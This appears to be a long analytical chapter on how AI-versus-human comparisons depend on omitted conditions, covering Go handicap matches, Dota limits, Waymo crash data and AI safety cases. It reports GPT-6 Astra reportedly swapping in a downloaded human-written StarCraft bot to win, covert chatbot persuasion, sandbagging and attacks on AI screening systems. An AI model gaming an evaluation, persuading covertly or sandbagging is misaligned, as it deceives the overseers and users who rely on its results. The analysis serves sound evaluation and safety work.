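Changing the format of a task can matter as much as changing its content. In their comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

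These results do not conflict. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people in conversations devoted to persuasion, so their study is evidence about which is more persuasive in that format. Velez and colleagues compared two formats for AI. Their one-point result doesn't show whether AI is more persuasive than people, because a person who tried to slip arguments into answers to everyday questions might do no better, or much worse.

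The covert and open chatbots differed in at least two ways. The covert one hid its purpose, and it could argue only when the user happened to raise the policy, which may have been rare. The open one had a whole conversation with the user about the policy. The covert chatbot's small effect may therefore be due to how little it argued rather than to its secrecy. An experiment could separate these explanations by having a chatbot argue openly but only in passing, or covertly but at length. The timing of the measurements also matters. People's opinions often drift back after a persuasive conversation, so an effect measured immediately afterwards will look larger than one measured weeks later.

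Results about AI persuasion may not extend beyond the conditions tested. The finding that AI is nearly three times as good as professionals at persuading people to donate came from people who had agreed to a conversation with a persuader. It does not show that a chatbot with millions of users could quietly shift an election. The covert experiment is closer to that situation, and it found a small effect, at least for one policy over eight weeks. But that is no reason to worry less about chatbots that argue openly, and people choose to have many such conversations.

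### The borrowed StarCraft bot

A model can also change the task by itself. On 2 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was competing in StarSkirmish, a tournament for the original StarCraft, with a program it had written. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026), the model was struggling, so it reportedly downloaded one of the top-ranked human-written bots and ran that instead. The organizers restored its earlier code.

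If they had not noticed and the bot had won, the score would have been real, but the obvious claim about it would have been false. The win would have been evidence that the human-written bot was better than the other entries, which was already likely given its ranking. It would have been almost no evidence about GPT-6 Astra's ability to devise a StarCraft strategy or turn one into code.

Some people would call the download resourceful, which is reasonable if the claim is that the model can get a job done by any permitted means. An employer who wants a working program may be delighted if an agent finds a good one instead of writing a bad one, provided that the licence allows it. But the human side must then have the same freedom, and the model would have almost no advantage over a person with an internet connection, who could have downloaded the same bot.

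GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is a similar case, because in both the model produced something that would score well without doing the work the score was supposed to measure. A scoreboard or an AI judge looking at a picture cannot detect this if it scores only the result. Organizers can prevent the simplest version by cutting off internet access during play, but that would also remove a tool that programmers normally use. A less restrictive option would be for organizers to list the outside code that entrants may use, record everything they run, and have someone check the winner's program before announcing what it has won at.

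## Handicap matches and conditions that drop out of reports

An even match shows which side is better, but seldom by how much. A handicap match gives one side a stated advantage, and a series of matches with different handicaps can show how large that advantage must be to change the result. Go and chess players have long used handicaps to make games between unequal players worth playing. The same method can be used to measure how much better an AI is than human players.

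### Finding the flip point

Let *h* be the size of the human's head start. The organizers change *h* in steps, keep every other condition fixed, and look for the value *h*\* at which

P(AI wins | *h*\*) = ½.

An even match has *h* = 0, so it shows only whether *h*\* is above or below zero. Once an AI wins 99% of even games, more of them add little information about the size of the gap. In an Elo-type model, the information one game gives about the gap is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the AI's chance of winning. This is 0.25 when *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* = 0.99, so a game near the flip point gives about as much information as 25 even games.

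The margin holds only for the time limits, hardware and opponent used to measure it. The same program may have a larger *h*\* with an hour per move than with 20 seconds.

### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games in Seoul against KataGo, the program that amateurs had earlier beaten with ring attacks. He agreed to play with a two-stone handicap, which meant he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. Shin said that beating an AI on even terms was impossible, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two were worth trying, according to 이 (2026), in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*.

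With this handicap, Black puts two stones on the board before White's first move. White normally gets about 7 points for moving second, but KataGo, playing White, got only half a point. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) valued the head start at about 17 points. In *go lives*, Nate Morse, an American Go teacher interviewed by Lantz, put it at 18 to 18.5.

Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during Shin's turns. It reportedly ran on one machine with a few consumer graphics cards.

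| Date | Shin's result | Points he lost from an 18.5-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Resigned after 245 moves | No final score |
| 19 July | Won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 21 July | Won by 11.5 points | 7 |

The last column is more informative than the 2–1 score because Shin would have lost both of the games he won if he had lost as many points in even games. Morse pointed out that 7 points is about the normal compensation for moving second, so in theory Shin could have made the third game close with no handicap beyond moving first and giving no compensation. Morse rejected this conclusion as absurd.

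He had good reason, because people play differently when they start with a lead. The match measured how well the best human can protect an 18-point lead. In the second game, Shin used a long memorized opening sequence that filled a whole corner, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. In the third, he avoided fights and, in Morse's view, knowingly gave up some points to keep the position simple. In an even game, he would have had no extra points to give up and would have had to take risks against a program that is at its best in complicated fights.

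Three games are also very few. By the 95% standard used earlier for short series, two wins out of three are compatible with any chance from about 14% to 98% that Shin would win a given game at this handicap. Other evidence suggests that the true figure may be in the lower half of that range. FineArt, the Chinese program, regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games and wins about 90% of them, by Morse's account. If Shin's chance had been only 10% per game, he would have won at least two out of three with probability

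3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 2.8%.

So he probably did better than professionals usually do against FineArt. He is the strongest player in the world by a wide margin, and he had five hours, while they had a minute per move. But the settings may also have made KataGo an easier opponent.

One such setting was KataGo's handicap mode. KataGo normally assumes its opponent will find the best reply, so it avoids traps that a perfect player would see through. In handicap mode it plays more aggressively, using what it learned in training games against copies of itself that could search less. Morse believed that the organizers had turned this mode down or off, and that KataGo could have won the second game with it on. He was not certain about the settings, because KataGo's strange opening move in the first game had made him think the mode was on.

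The effect of the 20-second limit is harder to judge. That hardware probably allowed tens of thousands of visits per move, well above the 4,096 at which older versions of KataGo were already much stronger than any human, so extra time might have added little. However, people who ran their own copies of KataGo for longer found different moves during the fighting in the second game. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, described a cruder test of the same condition in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. He recalled losing to an AI with a two-stone start, then barely winning when the AI had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time. This anecdote covers only a handful of games, and both sides' time seems to have changed at once, but it is a reason to think the time limit can matter.

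The match supports the claim that KataGo was about two stones stronger than the best human at these settings. It is not evidence that the two were equal, which Shin himself had ruled out, and it does not show how large the gap would be if KataGo searched for longer. The gap is presumably larger for other professionals.

More matches may narrow this down. Shin told 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) that he would like to try less favourable conditions next time. Morse had heard that the sponsors want to hold a match every year, perhaps keeping the two stones in 2027 but letting KataGo think during its opponent's turns and use its handicap mode. If Shin won again, they might reduce his head start to the first move and switch both features back off. These could be good contests, but they would not show how much each condition matters, because each step changes at least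 two. If Shin lost in 2027, for example, nobody would know which of the two features had caused the loss.

### Odds games in chess

Chess engines give odds by starting without a pawn or a piece. In January 2016, the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a different small advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Nakamura drew three and lost one. In 2020, Komodo played six games against the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each without a knight, and lost 5–1.

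Smerdon was a much weaker player than Nakamura, and Komodo had improved since Nakamura played it, yet knight odds were enough for Smerdon to win. So the handicap at which a grandmaster could start beating Komodo was somewhere between a pawn and a knight. Even games could not have shown this, because a strong engine wins nearly all of them.

Later engines raised the handicap at which the result flips. Developers trained versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero specifically for odds games, and these have beaten grandmasters at knight odds, at least in fast games. An ordinary engine that starts a knight down evaluates every line as losing against perfect play, so its evaluations do little to identify the line in which a human is most likely to go wrong. The odds versions learned to play lines that are difficult for a weaker opponent. Go programs have had much less training of this kind, so two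 stones may understate the margin that one could achieve on the same hardware.

### How the two stones disappeared

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published on 5 September 2026, does not mention the handicap in its headline or its first sentence, which calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. The article mentions the handicap stones only further down. Someone who stopped after the first sentence would reasonably conclude that the best human player had become stronger than KataGo.

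The claim that Shin was first is also wrong as worded, because a strong amateur had beaten KataGo years earlier with the ring attack and no head start. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) had reported more accurately in July that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a head start of two stones. The later version omitted both "official" and the two stones, and each omission made the achievement sound bigger.

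After the second game, 천's report for the Seoul newspaper Segye Ilbo mentioned the two-stone handicap in both the headline and the summary. When Shin won the series, the same newspaper's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) left it out of both. At another Seoul newspaper, 서울신문, *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) mentioned the handicap in its summary after the second game, but not in its headline. Two days later, the newspaper's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) mentioned it in neither.

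The handicap was more likely left out because Korean readers following the match already knew about it than out of support for the human side, though readers of an English-language games magazine six weeks later did not know. Segye Ilbo had also omitted the stones when Shin lost the first game. The headline of 이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, said that even Shin could not get past the wall of AI, and neither it nor the summary mentioned that he had started about 18 points ahead. That omission made KataGo look weaker than it was.

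A report can also keep a condition and still mislead about how much it matters. Lantz mentions the two stones immediately, but calls them "only a slight advantage", worth roughly one extra move. At the other extreme, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin began the third game with a 99% chance of winning. Figures like this normally come from a Go program and are calculated as if both sides play about equally well, which was known to be false in this match. FineArt won about 90% of its two-stone games, which is a better guide to what the stones are worth to a human professional.

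### The world champions headline

OpenAI titled its April 2019 announcement of the OG match "OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions". In the opening paragraph, OpenAI described the system as the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game. It also volunteered there that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had both beaten professionals in private but lost their live matches.

The limit of 17 heroes appears much further down, in a section on the attempt to add more heroes. The limit is part of a progress report on training there, with no connection made to the victory in the title. The banned items do not appear on the page.

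The research paper that followed in December, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, was more complete, but only its main text gives the two remaining differences from the regular game. The title makes no claim of superiority. The abstract claims both the defeat of the world champions and "superhuman performance on a difficult task", without mentioning any limit on heroes or items. That wording is defensible, since Dota with 17 heroes is certainly a difficult task, but almost everyone will take it to mean the whole game because the only task the abstract names is Dota 2.

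| | Headline or title | Opening or abstract | Further down |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC Gamer on Shin | No handicap | No handicap | Two stones |
| OpenAI's announcement | No limits | No limits | 17 heroes, but not the banned items |
| The Dota 2 paper | No claim of superiority | No limits | Both limits |

All three disclosed the main condition, but in a place where people who read only the top would miss it, and those people write many of the retellings.

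### Claims to be state of the art

When machine learning researchers claim superiority, it is usually over other models, and they usually call it "state of the art". According to Oh, often more than 30% of accepted papers at major conferences use the phrase in their abstracts. Oh's May 2026 study tried to measure how far such wording exceeds the evidence. It covered 1,702 pairs of leading models on ten leaderboards and tested whether the leader's advantage in each pair was large, consistent across tasks and stable.

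The leader failed at least one test in about 52% of the pairs. The failure rate ranged from 39% on a language benchmark to 75% on a time-series forecasting benchmark, and it was below half on four of the ten leaderboards. It also depended on the scoring rule. On the forecasting benchmark, the same models and datasets gave a rate of 62% when scored by the average size of the errors and 75% when scored by the average squared error, which lets one bad dataset dominate the score.

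The 52% is not the share of papers that exaggerate, because Oh counted the phrase in abstracts and tested the leaderboards separately, without checking individual papers' claims against their own results. Many of the pairs also compared models well below first place, whose developers might never have claimed to lead. Failing a test makes a lead fragile, but it doesn't make the lead false. The study does establish that a higher average, which is often the only basis for the phrase, frequently comes without the other things readers take the phrase to mean.

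Researchers probably know this already, as Oh expects critics to object, but the phrase remains common because a bold abstract helps a paper get published and reviewers rarely object. Oh therefore wants conferences to ask reviewers whether a paper's wording matches its statistics, which requires no new experiments. Reviewers answering that question would have caught the mismatch in the Dota abstract. The change would help less with news reports, because nobody checks a headline against the article before it spreads.

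### Wording that keeps the condition

Oh suggests replacing "state-of-the-art" with phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" and adding the share of tasks won, because readers may soon take "ranks first" as a general boast too. Claims about matches can be just as plain, as in a 观察者网 headline that translates as "Given two stones, world's top-ranked Korean player beats AI".

A headline can't include every condition, so it should include the one whose removal would be most likely to reverse the result. For Shin, that is the two-stone handicap, by his own account. For OpenAI Five, it is the limited hero pool, since OpenAI's attempt to train with up to 25 heroes had not reached professional level before the match.

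| Published headline | Rewritten with its main condition |
|---|---|
| Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine | Given a two-stone head start, top Go player beats leading AI 2–1 |
| OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions | OpenAI Five beats world champions at Dota 2 with 17 heroes |

The first rewrite is no longer than the part of the headline it replaces, and the second adds four words. An opening paragraph or abstract has room for the rest:

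*Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo in two games out of three. He began each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and had five hours to think. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns.*

This version is still good news for Shin's supporters, and readers who know about the 18 points can better appreciate how impressive it was to keep 11.5 of them.

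## What a safety case needs from a claim of superiority

A headline that omits a two-stone handicap misleads people about a Go match. If a safety case omits a similar condition, a company or regulator may allow an AI system to be used in a way that nobody has tested.

A safety case begins with a claim about a stated use, such as "this model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe while our staff work with it". It then divides that claim into narrower ones and supports each with evidence and an argument for why the evidence is relevant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies this method in a section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first of the section's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing.

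An argument can fail even when the evidence for it is sound. Anthropic's third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is "very unlikely". It rests on four supporting claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a safe model is four times as likely as an unsafe one to pass each of two tests. Starting from even odds, two independent passes make the odds 16 to 1 that the model is safe. But if an unsafe model that passes one test always passes the other, the second pass adds nothing and the odds stay at 4 to 1. An unsafe model that can tell when someone is testing it might pass several tests at once, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its case.

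A reviewer can therefore reject a safety case without rejecting its conclusion. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, which does not mean that the risk was high.

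### One comparison, three arguments

A comparison with humans can serve three arguments in a safety case. They differ in which error is dangerous, and in what it means if the test favoured the AI:

| Argument | Dangerous error | Effect of test conditions that favour the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement: the AI is better than people, so it can replace or check them | Overstating its ability | Weakens the argument |
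| Weakness: the AI is not capable enough to cause a certain harm | Understating its ability | Strengthens the argument, if the AI still fails |
| Threshold: the AI has outscored experts, so safeguards must apply | Missing a real danger | Safeguards may start too early |

If a model outscores biologists on a written test, it is reasonable to add safeguards against misuse. But the result is weak evidence that the model should replace the people who check laboratory safety, because the test did not involve a laboratory. A low score would not have shown that the model was harmless, since a better set-up might have raised the score.

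### Waymo and the closed freeway

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has some of the best evidence for a replacement argument. In September 2026, it reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reported that the cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver and that their advantage was even greater in crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo also reported a 95% reduction in serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

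The 82% reduction implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with 1,026 for human drivers. With that many crashes, random variation in Waymo's count would move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%. The human benchmark is a bigger source of doubt. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that data on human drivers' crashes are easy to get, while the equivalent data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through.

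An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favoured Waymo. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The two analyses cover different distances and may not count the same kinds of crash, so the lower figure does not refute the higher one. The average also hides differences between cities. The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that the result was different in Austin. Even so, this evidence strongly suggests that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the roads the cars normally use.

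On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred those same cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another incident, in which a car tried to pass a police traffic break, where patrol cars hold back traffic. The department called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. It had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the problem continued despite the company's corrective steps.

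Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept carrying passengers on city streets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

The ban is consistent with the 82%, because a car that drives into a work zone without hurting anyone adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, however often this happens. A safety case that measured only injuries would have missed the hazard until a car hit a road worker.

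An average can also hide a high crash rate in a small part of the driving. Let *s* be the share of human drivers' injury crashes that happen in some condition, such as on freeways. The AI has 18% as many crashes as humans overall, so even if every one of them happened in that condition, its crash rate there could be at most

0.18 / *s*

times the human rate. For a condition with 5% of the human crashes, that is 3.6 times. The cars could in principle be 3.6 times as dangerous as people in that condition and still have 82% fewer injury crashes overall. Nothing suggests that Waymo's freeway record is anywhere near this bad, but the overall figure cannot exclude it.

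Separate figures for each condition would help, though rare conditions take a lot of driving to measure. If a type of failure has never happened in *n* miles, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n* per mile. After 10 million freeway miles without one, it could still happen as often as once every 3.3 million miles. Staging hundreds of closures on a test track, with the cones and signs in awkward places, would test how a car handles them much faster than waiting for closures to turn up on the road.

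California's response fits the evidence well, since the department kept the use that had good evidence behind it and removed the other. A restriction in a test does not weaken a safety case if the same restriction applies in use. Manheim notes that driverless cars obey speed limits, so nobody knows whether they would remain safer than people if they drove much faster. This would seriously weaken a claim that AI is the better driver at any speed, but it hardly matters for a taxi service whose cars never exceed the limit.

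### An attacker chooses how often the attack happens

People try to get past AI systems that screen payments, filter dangerous questions or look for sabotage in computer code, whereas road crews do not close lanes to trap driverless cars. If one of these screening systems has a weakness, its failure rate depends on how often people exploit it.

Suppose that a share *q* of the opponents a system meets know an attack that works 95.7% of the time, the ring attack's success rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The others never succeed. The overall failure rate is

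P(failure) = 0.957 · *q* + 0 · (1 − *q*) = 0.957*q*.

If one opponent in a thousand knows the attack, the system fails in about 0.1% of encounters. Human checkers who made mistakes in 5% of encounters would look fifty times worse, and the developer could truthfully report that the AI was better.

That comparison treats *q* as a fact about the world, like the weather. For a system that handles requests, *q* is the share of requests that use the attack, and one person can send as many as the system will accept. With 10,000 ordinary requests a day:

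| Attack attempts a day | *q* | Failure rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 96 |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 8.7% | 957 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 47.9% | 9,570 |

The AI loses its advantage over the human checkers once *q* exceeds 5.2% (0.05 / 0.957). One attacker with a simple script could reach that with about 550 attempts a day. The system is the same in every row, so a developer who tested it only on ordinary requests would measure a failure rate of zero.

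Sometimes a single success is enough, for example if the attacker wants to steal a password file. An attack that works with probability *a* then succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *a*)ᵏ.

The ring attack succeeds 95.7% of the time, so two attempts give a 99.8% chance of at least one success. Even the 3.5% success rate that the attacker managed against ELF OpenGo without retraining would give a 51% chance after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. These figures apply only if nobody notices the failures. If the operator blocks an account after its second suspicious request, an attacker with one account is unlikely to succeed with a 3.5% attack. Limits on repeated attempts therefore belong in the safety case as separate evidence, along with some measure of how easily an attacker can open another account.

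When a system will face opponents like these, a replacement argument needs a deliberate search for weaknesses in the exact version that people will use. The searchers should have at least as much access, time and computing power as a plausible attacker. They should also train or devise new attacks after every fix, because KataGo's defences stopped the old attacks but failed against adapted ones. The report should state how much effort went into the search. For a system without opponents, such as a car, staged tests of rare and difficult conditions take the place of attacks.

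In both cases, the measured failures have to include the ones that matter in use, even if no one has been harmed yet. The human comparison should involve the people the system would replace, with their usual tools, and meet a standard such as the checklist by Wei and colleagues. Finally, the permitted use should be limited to the conditions tested, and the operator needs a way to stop the system quickly if it fails. Waymo could withdraw from freeways and keep operating in cities, but an operator that had dismissed its human staff might be unable to withdraw its system even partly.

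### When the model's weakness is the safeguard

A developer can also argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do a certain kind of damage. For instance, causing a catastrophe might require weeks of work by a skilled team, and the model cannot match such a team.

This was the main reason METR's reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment in 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They gave more weight to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and lacked confidence that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight, since they worked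 only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but removed nothing.

Restrictions that favour the model weakened the claims of superiority in the Dota and StarCraft matches, but they strengthen evidence that a model is weak. Five invulnerable couriers made it less clear that OpenAI Five was better than professionals, but a loss to amateurs would have been stronger evidence of weakness with the couriers than without them. Someone testing a weakness argument should therefore give the model every advantage: the best available test set-up, good tools, plenty of time, expert hints and many attempts. A minimal set-up could make a model look much weaker than it is. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 without its developer's memory features.

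Testers are running out of tasks that are hard enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's August report, 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on its abilities, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model previously tested by METR had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This judgement relied partly on the trend from earlier models and on limited information from Anthropic.

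Even a complete failure would have set a fairly loose limit. If a model fails all of 38 tasks, the 95% upper bound on its chance of solving another task like them is

1 − 0.05^(1/38) ≈ 7.6%.

At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 55% of the time. That matters if the harm requires only one success and failed attempts have no consequences for the model. It matters less for a plan with many steps, all of which must work. A tester can get a tighter limit by choosing tasks that are clearly easier than the harm but necessary for it. If a model with every advantage cannot complete an early step, the difficulty of the later steps matters little.

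A model might also do badly on purpose. Anthropic's report discusses "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model would hold back a little across many tasks. In its March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had raised the related problem of models recognizing tests. If a model chose to fail, its failures don't establish an upper limit on its ability, however many there are. Training the model directly on similar tasks makes sandbagging harder, and comparing its test results with its best work in normal use may reveal a gap. Neither method fully solves the problem, so a safety case has to give reasons to believe that the model was trying.

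The argument also holds only for a limited time. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from that summer's models was very low, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4. A year later, much the same reasoning supported the verdict for far more capable models. Both verdicts were probably right, but that does not make a third one safe. Anthropic itself warns that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. Developers need to repeat the tests for every new model, and for an existing one when somebody finds a better set-up.

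A safety case should leave a margin between the tested ability and the dangerous one, to allow for improvements that outsiders make after release. Somebody independent should also be able to see the evidence. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That is a real concern when the evidence describes how to speed up AI research, but the redactions mean that other experts have to trust METR's reading of data that, by METR's account, often had several plausible interpretations.

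### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In 2025, Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which has 322 questions combining text and images about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions that matched their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

Novices with a chatbot can also achieve high scores. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices averaged 27.7% on the virology test with language models and 5.1% with only the internet. Their score with language models was above the experts' average, even though the experts had answered questions in their own fields. Across all the study's tests, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16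 is the ratio of the odds.

All of this happened on a screen, whereas Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested what novices could do in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks, three of which made up the core of a process for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

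| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (p = 0.059). The AI group also grew its cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

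The trial is good evidence that a model can outscore virologists on a written test without turning beginners into competent laboratory workers. The test measured whether a model could answer an expert's well-posed question. A beginner has to know what to ask, recognize a bad answer, and follow a good one without contaminating the cells.

But the trial does not prove that models are too weak to help someone make a dangerous virus. So few people finished the core tasks that the groups differed by only one person in the main comparison. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these completion rates would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The participants had four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Newer models and specialized tools were available by the time the results appeared, and Hong and colleagues warn against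 treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Some conditions favoured the participants, who practised the steps separately and had equipment and materials that a real attacker would need to obtain. Those conditions would support an argument that the models are too weak, but they do not make up for the fact that untrained people were using the AI.

For a threshold argument, such uncertainty is a reason to act. Let *p* be the probability that the test result reflects a real danger, *H* the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* their cost. The safeguards are worth having when

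*p* · *H* > *C*.

If *H* is a thousand times *C*, precautions are worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%. The trial lowered a reasonable estimate of *p* for the models of mid-2025, but the estimate is still far above 0.1%. A restricted win over experts can therefore justify precautions even if the person deciding on them thinks the win is probably an artefact of the test.

Filters still have a drawback, because they also block legitimate biologists. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the company's very strong biological safeguards as costly. To justify them, he cited concerning results in trials of how much AI helps people with biology, and potential attempts at misuse that the company had seen and blocked, so he did not rely on a written test alone.

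A model can also pass a threshold without being dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

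A developer should fix the threshold and the accompanying safeguards before seeing the score, when there is less temptation to explain the result away. In a safety case, a human baseline that is too high is a greater concern than one that is too low. Weak experts trigger the safeguards early, which wastes money, but an unrealistically high human score can prevent them from being triggered at all. If a developer had required a model to beat the 100% listed for humans on ARC-AGI-2, no score could have triggered the safeguards. Later evidence may justify relaxing them, but it has to meet the standard for a weakness argument, which a disappointing trial with novices does not.

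### Humans fail worst-case tests too

One objection to this testing is that no human could pass it. Drivers sometimes enter closed lanes by mistake, fraudsters fool experienced bank staff, and nobody has proved that a particular doctor is safe with every patient. If regulators had demanded such proof from Waymo, its cars would still be off the road, and by the company's estimate there would have been 841 more injury crashes.

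The objection is right that proof is impossible, because nobody can try every strategy in Go, let alone every road layout or every message a person could type. But a safety case can rely on a comparison instead. Testers can spend the same effort trying to fool the AI and the people it would replace, then compare how often and how badly each fails. If the human staff fall for a forged invoice half the time and the AI does so a third of the time, the AI may be an improvement, even though it is far from secure.

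It is still reasonable to ask more of the AI, because its copies share their flaws. Suppose a company has 1,000 human checkers, and a certain trick has an independent 5% chance of fooling each of them. An attacker who tries it on all of them will fool about 50. If the company instead uses 1,000 copies of one program that has a 5% chance of containing the flaw, the expected number of failures is still 50, but there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 fail together. People's mistakes are not fully independent, since people share training and habits, but they are seldom identical. People also notice a trick and warn their colleagues, while a fixed program will keep failing until its developers intervene. A successful software correction can reach every copy within hours, but Waymo's corrections after the incidents in May evidently did not succeed.

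The objection has much less force against a weakness argument. Nobody asks people to prove they couldn't build a biological weapon, because very few have the skills and those few can't make them available to millions of strangers. A widely available model might, so it makes sense to look harder for its upper limits than for any one person's.

Regulators also license human drivers without proof. They give a short test, assume that someone who can park and merge can probably manage a closed lane, and can suspend the licence if a driver shows otherwise. That assumption is weaker for a machine, so the power to suspend matters more. California's restriction on Waymo will last until the company shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Another 271 million miles on city streets would be poor evidence of that.

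## What a forecast needs from a claim of superiority

A forecaster who mistakes a restricted win for a general one will expect too much of AI too soon, but dismissing the win because of its restrictions may lead to forecasts that are years too late. Surveys of AI researchers contain examples of both mistakes because they asked people to date specific achievements.

### The StarCraft question of 2016

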